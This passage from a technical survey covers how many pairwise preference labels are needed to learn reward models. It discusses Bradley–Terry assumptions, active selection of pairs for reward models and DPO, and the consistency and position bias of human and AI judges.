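The logarithm comes from having to find the relevant features. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000, and singling out one of them takes 43 bits. A label supplies at most one bit, so even a perfect labeller would have to answer at least 43 questions in the worst case before the learner could be sure which features mattered. Another thousand irrelevant features would add only about 5 bits.

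Yao and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds for this rate, but the method that attains it has to try every possible set of k features, which is impractical. A practical alternative penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Without further assumptions, the upper bound for this method is of order √(k·log d/n), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows. The method nearly matches the best rate, at (k/n)·log d, if the training pairs let the learner tell the relevant features apart from the rest. For example, if accurate responses in the data were always longer too, the learner could not tell which of the two properties people liked, whatever penalty it used.

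They also tried the penalty on real preference data. When they trained only the last layer of a Llama model, which had 2,048 features, accuracy on unseen labels improved by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network, it improved by 0.9%. The penalty helped, but this is weak evidence that human preferences depend on few features. The comparison model had no penalty on its last layer, so other forms of regularisation might have helped as well. The share of features the method kept also rose with the amount of data, from about 4.5% at 800 labels to 7.5% at 3,200 on one dataset, so the experiment doesn't identify a fixed small k.

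### Picking the best response

A learner that only has to pick the best response can tolerate errors in its reward estimates as long as the best response still gets the highest estimate. Chen and Tan (2024) study this task for a fixed set of prompts and responses in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*. They measure regret, the average gap between the reward of the best response and that of the chosen one.

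Their method, RL-LOW, first calculates how often each response won in each compared pair and turns these win rates into estimated gaps. To estimate the gap between any two responses, it combines the estimates from the compared pairs, with weights chosen to keep the variance low. It then picks the response that comes out ahead of all the others. For large enough n, the expected regret is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{C\,H}\right), \qquad H=\max\frac{v}{\Delta^2}$$

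The maximum is taken over all prompts and all responses other than the best one. Δ is the gap between that response and the best, and v measures how imprecisely the data estimate this gap. If a tenth of all labels compare the two responses directly and there is no indirect evidence, v is 10. C is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. The hardness H contains the familiar 1/Δ² law, but Δ is the gap between the responses the learner has to choose between. The training pairs may have quite different gaps, and they help by keeping v small.

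An exponential rate sounds much better than 1/√n, but the two are compatible. Suppose a learner has 1,000 labels on one pair and goes with the majority:

- At a gap of 0.2, it picks the wrong response less than 0.1% of the time, for an expected regret of about 0.0002.
- At a gap of 0.05, it is wrong 21% of the time, and the expected regret is about 0.011.
- At a gap of 0.01, it is wrong 44% of the time, but each mistake costs so little that the expected regret is only about 0.004.

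For any fixed gap, more labels eventually make mistakes exponentially rare. But with n labels, some gap is always narrow enough to cause frequent mistakes and wide enough for them to matter. This worst gap shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the regret. Chen and Tan prove a 1/√n upper bound for RL-LOW too. They also prove a lower bound that matches the exponential rate, up to the constant in the exponent, for a broad class of problems.

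The result requires that the feature differences in the training pairs be enough to reconstruct the difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, no method can reliably find the best response, even with unlimited labels. In the analysis, the number of labels on each compared pair also grows in proportion to n, whereas a chatbot dataset usually grows by adding new pairs.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They assume instead that it varies smoothly and that the best response usually wins clearly. Their margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given alternative with a probability of less than ½ + t:

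$$\text{share of prompts} \le c\, t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

An α near 0 imposes almost no restriction, and an α near 1 makes narrow wins extremely rare. If the squared error of the learned rewards is E, the regret is at most of order E^(1/(3−2α)). The exponent is 1/3 without the margin condition and approaches 1 as α does. For example, if E is 0.01 and we ignore constants, the bound falls from 0.22 without the condition to about 0.01 as α approaches 1.

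The improvement is smaller than it looks. A learner picks a response that is worse by Δ only if its errors on the two responses add up to at least Δ, so the regret is at most a constant times √E. This gives an exponent of 1/2 without any margin condition, and the theorem improves on that only when α is above 1/2.

Luo and colleagues attribute the faster rate to clear, high-quality preference data. But their condition rules out only prompts on which the best response is hard to pick out. It allows any number of near-ties between two mediocre responses. They use the condition only when converting errors in the reward into regret, so the same errors cause less regret. The result doesn't show that removing close pairs from a training set would help.

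The full guarantee for neural networks also requires a very large number of labels. For a reward with ten inputs and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, two well-behaved derivatives), halving the bound on E takes 128 times as many labels. A language model has thousands of inputs, which makes the formula useless for planning how many labels to collect.

| Result | What the learner estimates | Rate | Matching lower bound |
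|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Gaps among d responses | Squared error d/n | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gaps from d features | Error √(d/n), times a factor exponential in the reward range | For √(d/n) only |
| Kadıoğlu and colleagues | Weights of d features, with N reused items | dN·log³N/ε² labels | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Gaps from k relevant features out of d | Squared error (k/n)·log(d/k) | Yes, but the optimal method is impractical |
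| Chen and Tan | Best response in a fixed set | Regret e^(−n/(CH)) | Yes, in the exponent |
| Luo and colleagues | Best response, with a neural reward model | Regret E^(1/(3−2α)) | No |

### When the Bradley–Terry model fits

Most of these results rely on the Bradley–Terry model or a close relative. Pukdee and colleagues ask when a dataset justifies this assumption. They prove that the model fits if, for each prompt, the process that produces the winner is independent of the process that produces the loser. The reward is then

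$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where p₊ is the probability that the first process produces response y to prompt x, and p₋ the probability that the second one does. If a developer takes all winners from a strong model and all losers from a weak one, the learned reward therefore measures how typical a text is of the strong model. Whether people would like the text is a separate question.

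Independence is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to fit, but not necessary. If two responses come from the same model and a person picks one according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the winner and the loser aren't independent, but Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. The theorem's converse is weaker in that whenever Bradley–Terry fits, some independent process would produce the same preferences, even if the actual data came about differently.

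Pairs made by editing strongly violate independence, since the winner nearly determines the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that the model may not fit. It clearly doesn't fit if the corrected version of an answer wins every time by construction, because no finite reward gap can produce a win rate of 100%.

When no Bradley–Terry model fits the true choice probabilities, training still converges to the one closest to them in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that occur more often in the data count for more, so the choice of pairs affects what the learner converges to as well as how fast. In a simulation with 131,072 labels, predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model fitted and 6.6 points when it didn't. More labels can't remove the error that comes from using the wrong model.

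### Predicting the order of new pairs

For the task developers mostly care about, Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy, the share of new pairs that the learner orders correctly. With high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr(|\Delta|\ge k)-\frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

To derive this, we choose any threshold k and assume the learner gets every test pair with a gap below k wrong. It can get any other pair wrong only if its error on that pair is at least k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error this large is at most the average squared error divided by k². The last step bounds this average by a complexity term divided by the connectivity λ, with D a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks as the number of labels grows.

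Suppose 95% of test pairs have a gap of at least 1, and the average squared error is 0.04. With k = 1, the learner orders at least 91% of pairs correctly. If all the test gaps were a fifth as wide and the error stayed the same, the corresponding k would be 0.2. The second term would then be 100%, so the bound would guarantee nothing at that k.

Connectivity here generalises the links between responses to any kind of reward model. Two candidate reward functions can differ on the gaps of the training pairs and on the test responses, and λ is the smallest ratio of the first difference to the second over all candidates. If λ is tiny, two reward functions can fit the training data almost equally well and still order the test pairs very differently. For a fixed list of responses, λ reduces to the quantity that the results of Shah and colleagues depend on. With 100 responses, it is about 2 when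 people compare every pair and about 0.001 when they compare only neighbours in a chain.

The Δ in the bound is the gap of a test pair. The gaps of the training pairs don't appear in the bound, so it doesn't show that close pairs are bad training data. Deleting every close pair from the training set leaves the first term unchanged, because the people whose preferences the model predicts still find the same test pairs close. The deletion may even lower λ by removing links.

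The bound doesn't show that close pairs are good training data either. Like the analysis of linear rewards, it replaces the information in each label, p(1−p), with the lowest value possible for the given range of rewards, so it doesn't reflect the advantage that close pairs have in Fisher information. It is also only an upper bound on the error. It guarantees that the squared error shrinks as 1/√n in typical cases, while the results for linear rewards give a faster rate of 1/n.

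### Simulations with easy and hard negatives

Pukdee and colleagues tested both terms in an artificial setting with 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. A neural network defined the true rewards, which lay between −1 and 1.

For the first term, they replaced the rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the narrowest gap to 0.125. Learners were more accurate with the evenly spaced rewards, especially when they had few labels and on the pairs that had been closest. But this change both widened the test gaps and made the training labels on those pairs less noisy. The result shows that a preference with wider gaps is easier to learn, though it doesn't show which pairs to use to learn a given preference.

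For the second term, they kept the rewards fixed and varied how they drew the losers (also called negatives). They drew each response with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is its reward. An α below zero favours low-reward losers ("easy negatives"), and an α above zero favours high-reward ones ("hard negatives").

| α | Losers | Winners | Estimated connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | Almost all from the bottom | Almost all from the bottom | 0.03 |
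| −4 | Mostly low-reward | Mostly low-reward | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | Slightly low-reward | Slightly high-reward | 3.97 |
| 0 | Uniform | Slightly high-reward | 3.28 |
| 4 | Mostly high-reward | Mostly high-reward | 0.49 |
| 16 | Almost all from the top | Almost all from the top | 0.006 |

Connectivity and accuracy were low at both extremes. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, which is unsurprising because λ describes the worst case over all candidate reward functions, and the true one may be easier to learn.

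The labels "easy" and "hard" are misleading here. To keep the true reward fixed, the winners have to follow e^((α+1)r), so they shift along with the losers. With extremely easy negatives, the learner trains on terrible responses beating other terrible ones, rather than excellent responses beating terrible ones. The experiment therefore compares narrow coverage with broad coverage, not close training pairs with lopsided ones. Both extremes do badly because they leave out most of the responses in the test.

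In a third simulation, they multiplied all rewards by a constant and then chose the losers to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the rewards were far apart, but when they were close together, better connectivity couldn't make up for the narrow gaps.

### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. For each dataset, they trained only a linear final layer on top of a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labeled by a separate reward model.

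| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest gaps but beats both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but wider gaps, and performs best. The paper concludes that a reward model needs both high connectivity and wide gaps.

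Four datasets are too few to establish this, and UltraFeedback may have done best simply because the test pairs also came from it. The two safety datasets don't fit the pattern well. Compared with HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF has a slightly narrower average gap and about a quarter of the connectivity, yet its accuracy is no lower. The gaps in the table also come from the trained models, so a wide gap may reflect a model's overconfidence.

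The absolute values of the connectivity λ are hard to interpret. By definition, λ is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, so UltraFeedback should score close to 1 on its own test set if the two splits are alike, but it scores about 0.0009. With thousands of features and only 10,000 pairs, the estimate may reflect the sparsest directions in the sample more than how well the datasets match. Comparing the values between datasets may still be useful.

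### Comparing responses when scores are available

When a developer has a numerical score for every response, they can train a model to predict each score directly (the pointwise method) or to predict the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt (the pairwise method). *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods.

Suppose a grader gives two answers to an easy question 8 and 7 points, and two answers to a hard question 4 and 3. The pointwise method has to fit the four-point drop between the questions, which is irrelevant to choosing an answer. If the reward model can't represent this drop, trying to fit it can distort the model's estimates of what makes one answer better than another. In the pairwise method, the drop cancels, leaving a one-point difference for each question.

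When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions, the error bound for the pointwise method contains a term for this distortion that doesn't shrink with more data, while the pairwise bound has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pointwise method fails and the pairwise method succeeds, so the pairwise method's advantage isn't just a result of loose bounds.

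For rewards that are weighted sums of features, neither method is always better. Subtracting scores removes the distortion, but it also discards information about differences between prompts and doubles the noise variance if the two scores are independently noisy. If the responses to each prompt have very similar features, little signal remains after subtraction. Pointwise training can then be more accurate if the reward model fits the differences between prompts reasonably well.

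These results concern differences between numerical scores, which retain the size of each gap. They don't measure how much a learner loses when a developer records only which option scored higher.

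## Does choosing which pairs to ask about reduce the number needed?

A learner that chooses its own pairs can skip questions whose answers it can already predict. If labels had no noise, this would greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reduction is smaller and depends on the task. In recent experiments with language models, the reduction ranged from sixfold to none.

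### Searching for an exchange rate

Suppose a person's reward depends only on accuracy and warmth. A learner has to estimate the exchange rate between them, meaning how many extra points of warmth make up for losing one point of accuracy. If one response in every pair is better on both features, a labeller without noise always picks it, whatever the exchange rate. After a million such labels, the learner can predict the label for any further pair of this kind, but it still has no information about the exchange rate.

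*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses such pairs to prove that passive learning can fail to recover a reward's weights even without noise. Prediction is easier, because the learner only has to be right about the kinds of pairs it encounters. With m features, on the order of m/ε noiseless labels are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of new pairs, if these come from the same population as the training pairs.

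Noise can make the weights easier to recover. Suppose the two weights are positive and add up to 1, and one response is 2 points better than another on accuracy and 1 point better on warmth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins 73% of the time if only warmth counts and 88% of the time if only accuracy counts. We can therefore work out the weights from the win rate, if the model is right about how win rates depend on the gap.

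A learner that chooses its pairs doesn't need this help, because it can offer a choice between one extra point of accuracy and varying amounts of extra warmth. The table shows such a search for a true exchange rate of 1.3, starting from a possible range of 0 to 4. The last two columns assume weights of 1.3 for accuracy and 1 for warmth.

| Warmth offered against 1 point of accuracy | Noiseless answer | Remaining range | Reward gap | Chance of this answer with noise |
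|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Warmth | 0 to 2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 1 | Accuracy | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 1.5 | Warmth | 1 to 1.5 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 1.25 | Accuracy | 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.05 | 51% |

Each noiseless answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to 0.004. Ge and colleagues extend the search to m features and show that on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions are enough to estimate the weights to within a distance of ε. For ten features and an error of 0.01, that is about 70 questions. The learner must construct responses with exactly the feature differences each question requires, which is much harder with texts than with numbers.

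The gaps in the table shrink because the search closes in on the point where the labeller likes both responses equally, so selection tends towards close pairs.

With Bradley–Terry noise, the chance of getting all four answers right is only 11%. To be 95% confident in the fourth answer alone, the learner would need to take the majority of about 4,300 labels. It needs far fewer if the question scales up both amounts. A choice between 10 points of accuracy and 12.5 points of warmth tests the same exchange rate at a gap of 0.5, where about 43 labels are enough.

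Ge and colleagues' method for noisy labels also repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repeats is of order 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer at a gap of ε/√(m−1). For ten features and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 1.4 million repeats of every question. If the features of passively collected responses varied evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the Fisher information implies that about 2.4 million labels in total would be enough. The paper's comparison favours active learning, but it uses a rate of about √m/ε that doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem does establish that a learner with a free choice of pairs can always recover the weights, while whether a passive learner can do so depends on which pairs it gets.

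Noise also affects passive prediction. Ge and colleagues show that no efficient guarantee can cover every population of pairs, because a population might consist entirely of near-ties. They obtain an efficient guarantee by assuming the features are spread out enough to make near-ties rare.

### Ranking many items

Choosing which pairs to ask about can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed when a learner has to rank many items whose features it knows. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), Jamieson and Nowak place n items in a space with d dimensions and assume that a person ranks them by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Each noiseless comparison shows which side of a boundary the ideal point is on. There are about n²/2 pairs, each with its own boundary, and together these boundaries divide the space into at most about n^(2d) regions, each with its own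 ranking. With 1,000 items and five dimensions, identifying the right region takes at least about 90 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, while a sorting method that ignores the features needs at least 8,500.

To come close to this minimum, the learner adds items to the ranking one at a time. It asks about a pair only if the pair's boundary crosses the region where the ideal point could still be, because otherwise the earlier answers already settle the result. On average, the number of questions grows in proportion to d·log n. A learner that picks pairs at random mostly asks questions whose answers it could have worked out.

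With noisy labels, the learner has to ask about close pairs many times, so the size of each gap matters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a learner that must name the better response in every pair of a given pool. For each pair, it calculates a confidence interval for the reward gap. An interval from 0.5 to 4.5 is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the winner is clear. An interval from −0.3 to 0.7 is much narrower and leaves the winner open. A rule that looks only at the width would ask about the first pair, while Zhao and Jun's rule asks about the second. It picks the pair with the largest value of

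$$\text{half the width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This is 0.3 for the open pair and −0.5 for the settled one.

Zhao and Jun give an example in which the saving is large. There are d pairs, each testing a different feature. One pair has a small gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based on width spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the closest one needs, on the order of d/ε² in total. Their rule stops asking about a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

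Half of those 200 labels still go to a single near-tie. This makes sense only if the learner must order every pair correctly, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses does very little harm. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) lets the learner misplace a limited number of items when it sorts them into two groups, so the learner can leave the closest pairs undecided.

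Zhao and Jun also analyse a more elaborate method, whose main term is within a constant factor of the best possible if the gaps are bounded. This method ends by repeating all of its chosen questions and estimating the reward from the new answers only, because the confidence intervals assume that the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

Robots learn rewards from comparisons too. For example, a person might watch two ways of driving through traffic and pick the better one. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that one choice carries far less information than a full demonstration, so it is important to choose the questions well.

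Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, works as follows:

1. The learner keeps a collection of candidate reward functions, each with a weight for how plausible it is. The weights add up to 1.
2. For each possible pair, it works out what either answer would do. An answer multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer, so the total weight falls.
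3. It asks about the pair for which even the less effective answer removes the most weight.
4. After the real answer, it rescales the weights to add up to 1 and starts again.

The amounts of weight that the two answers remove always add up to 1, so no question is guaranteed to remove more than half. A question about two identical options reaches this maximum, because every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance and either answer therefore halves all the weights. Rescaling then restores the original weights, so the learner gains nothing from the answer.

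Information gain fixes this by subtracting the part of the learner's uncertainty that comes from noise in the labeller's answer. Suppose only two equally plausible candidates are left. In the trade-off below, the reward gap is 2.5 under one candidate and −2 under the other.

| Pair | Weight removed for certain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical responses | 50% | 0 bits |
| The trade-off | 48% | 0.54 bits |

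Volume removal picks the pair of identical responses, while information gain picks the pair that involves a trade-off. The subtraction in information gain also steers the learner away from questions a person would find hard to answer.

Stanford's slides report a driving simulation in which the car drove erratically before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. Learning a small reward function evidently doesn't take many answers. But the results don't show how many randomly chosen questions would have achieved the same.

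Optimal design starts from the Fisher information matrix, which adds up what all the labels so far reveal about the weights. Different versions summarise the matrix in different ways. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the estimated weights, and E-optimal design improves the direction about which the learner knows least. The most common version for reward models, D-optimal design, shrinks the volume of the region in which the weights plausibly lie. For a single new pair, the slides give its gain as

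$$\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,v\big)$$

Here p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and v is the variance of the learner's estimate of the reward gap. For identical responses, v is zero, so the gain is zero. The gain is 0.025 for a perfectly balanced pair whose gap the learner already knows well (v = 0.1). It is 0.35, or 14 times as much, for a pair with a predicted gap of 2 in a direction the learner has hardly explored (v = 4). D-optimal design therefore favours close pairs only when the learner is about equally unsure of all the gaps.

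Under the Bradley–Terry model, none of these rules can make the error in the estimated rewards shrink faster than 1/√n, because the Fisher information in a single label is limited. The slides' guarantee for active DPO, an error of order d/√n, depends on n in the same way as the passive bounds. Selection can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate rewards by some factor, but it can't give the exponential savings possible in a noiseless search.

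### Selecting pairs for reward models

The slides also mention that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs, but they don't tie this figure to an experiment. Shen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of D-optimal design for reward models. They compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's sets of helpful and harmless conversations, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs. The method under test picked between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs, and an existing reward model labelled them. They then trained the new reward model on all the labels so far.

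Two versions of D-optimal design, a plain one and one that took earlier rounds into account, did better than the six alternatives at ordering responses to new prompts and at picking the best of 500. Other methods were less stable from run to run. Smaller batches helped because the learner could update its predictions more often. All the methods became more efficient when they could pair responses to different prompts, and the rule that always picks the closest pairs improved the most. A reward model can score any two responses, but people may not be able to reliably compare, for example, a poem with a tax tip.

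Zhao and Jun ran a similar test on the same kind of conversations, using the dataset's own labels. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, requested labels for 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up later, as expected, since a few labels aren't enough to identify which pairs are close. Zhao and Jun's rule combines both criteria and produced the most accurate reward models throughout. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, however, the rule's advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals for the improvements included zero.

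### Selecting pairs for DPO

DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, so pairs that are good for training a reward model may not be good for DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested both uses. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, predicted each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and used a selection rule to pick two. A large language model then scored both, and the higher-scoring one became the winner. The table gives the improvement in percentage points over the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

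| Selection rule | Pair it picks | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain result | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that both look among the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that looks best and one that looks worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
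| DeltaUCB | The pair whose gap could plausibly be widest | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The last two rules are new, and both look for wide gaps. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, and random pairs also did well. Melikidze and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models benefit more from variety than from wide gaps. InfoMax beat random selection on RewardBench 2 by 1.9 points, just below the 2 points they consider meaningful.

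Double Thompson sampling found good responses but paired them with others that were almost as good, so DPO learned less from these pairs than from random ones. A high-quality winner alone therefore doesn't explain the success of the new rules.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. More than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's advantage over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model compares the answers. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, though only when there were many of them. The method also reduces only the number of labels needed, and it first has to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

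Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model in training writes the responses itself. Their selection rule kept the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. When GPT-5-mini labelled pairs for harmlessness, the random pairs led to higher win rates against the starting model for all three models in the test:

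| Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% |
| Gemma-2B | 69% | 65% |

When a strong reward model labelled the pairs, the differences were mostly small. Selecting pairs also made each round of training take 181 seconds instead of 9.

Selecting pairs did have one advantage, a smaller loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. With two other reward models as labellers, Gemma-2B lost 10 and 12 points after training on random pairs, but almost nothing after training on selected ones. Each average covers only three runs, whose results vary enormously, and a few collapsed models account for most of the loss. A collapsed model can still have a high win rate. One model ended up giving an empty response to all 16 test prompts, yet the reward model preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

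Both experiments favoured pairs with wide predicted gaps, so the choice between close and lopsided pairs can't explain why one succeeded and the other didn't. The source of the responses is a likelier reason. Thirty different models produce answers of very uneven quality, so a selection rule can gain a lot by finding the best and the worst. Answers from a single model tend to be more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model in training already learns most of what it can from random pairs of its own responses. They tested only one rule, though, and a rule that selected for variety might have done better.

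*ActiveDPO* (2025) adds that the best pairs depend on the language model being trained, so pairs chosen for one model may suit another less well. Its method measures how much a pair would change the model. Without a correction, this measure favours long responses, because they tend to produce larger changes even when they are uninformative. According to the paper, all active methods should perform about equally well on very noisy datasets.

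## How reliably are close pairs labelled, and do ties or strength ratings help?

The calculations so far assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which collecting enough labels identifies the better response even in a close pair. People and AI judges answer less consistently on close pairs, as the model predicts. But some of their errors favour the same side every time, and collecting more labels doesn't correct those errors.

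### How consistently people label close pairs

The most direct test is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on stored memories about the person. The scale ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

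| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |

The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few repeats it could be chance (a rough 95% interval is −7 to 37 points). The other 12 slight preferences changed on repeat, but some may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed.

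The result for "much better" is more surprising, because people who say it are evidently far from certain to repeat that judgement. If we ignore ties and assume a person picks one response with the same probability p on both occasions, they agree with themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 74% then corresponds to a p of about 85% and a reward gap of about 1.7.

Disagreement between people has a similar pattern. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. When two people both preferred an answer, they agreed well on which one, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

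The 63% is weaker evidence than it seems for the conclusion that people mostly disagree about whether a pair is close, and seldom about which response is better. These people called 23% of pairs ties. If they had answered at random with that rate of ties, about 54% of their disagreements would still have been between a tie and a decisive choice.

### How consistently AI judges label close pairs

Language models, which developers increasingly use as judges, have the same difficulty. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they were much closer in quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A pair counted as inconsistent if the judge's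 verdict on the two answers changed with their order.

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

All 13 models tested were less consistent on the hard set. The 20 students judged a sample of 50 questions, and different students saw each order, so their consistency figures also include disagreement between people. Even so, only three of the models were more consistent than the students on hard pairs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

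The judges were inconsistent partly because they changed their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge first wrote down criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16%.

Casu and colleagues measured a different kind of consistency in six judges, three of them text-diffusion models, by asking the same question twice in the same order. The judges repeated their verdicts 81% to 97% of the time. The best judges were almost perfectly consistent on mathematics and science, where questions have one right answer, and less consistent on open-ended prompts. Consistency fell most on pairs of similar quality.

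A consistent judge can still disagree with people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human labels on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. The scores of language models, reward models and AI judges correlated noticeably less with the human ratings on pairs that people considered similar in quality, and also on pairs they disagreed about. Some of this drop is unavoidable. If we keep only pairs with small differences, noise in the human average makes up a larger share of the remaining variation, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect judge.

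Older reward models also did slightly worse when responses were similar. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), one version of InternLM2 matched human preferences on 63.1% of pairs with English prompts and 59.3% of pairs with similar responses. For an ensemble of AI judges, agreement fell only from 69.1% to 68.2%. Similar responses aren't always close in reward, which may be one reason the drops were small.

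### Random and systematic errors

How much these errors matter depends on whether they are random. Collecting more labels can overcome random errors, but it may take many more. If a labeller guesses at random on half of all questions, the better response's edge over a coin toss is halved. For a pair with a gap of 0.2, a majority vote then needs roughly 1,080 labels instead of 270 to be right 95% of the time.

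Now suppose the labeller pays attention but favours longer responses, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer one. If the worse response is longer, the better response wins only 43% of the time. The majority of 1,000 labels will then almost certainly be wrong, and further labels only make the learner more confident in the mistake. The same bias would hardly matter on a pair with a gap of 4. Systematic errors therefore do the most damage on close pairs, even if the bias is no stronger there.

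Swapping the order of two responses can distinguish random errors from a bias towards one position. A judge that errs at random will pick the first position in both orders about as often as the second. Zarei, Chang and colleagues ran this test in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), using summaries of 200 newspaper articles. Four language models wrote the summaries, and four judges compared them without the option of a tie. The judges' choices were far from symmetrical. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%.

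When the summaries came before the article, DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the second summary. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better, but they had no human labels to check this. The two summaries were hardly more alike in wording in pairs where judges contradicted themselves than in other pairs, though in nearly all pairs they were very similar.

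*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. When a judge compared two scientific papers in both orders, its answers were more consistent if the papers' review scores were further apart. The effect was statistically significant but weak, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen papers of clearly different quality.

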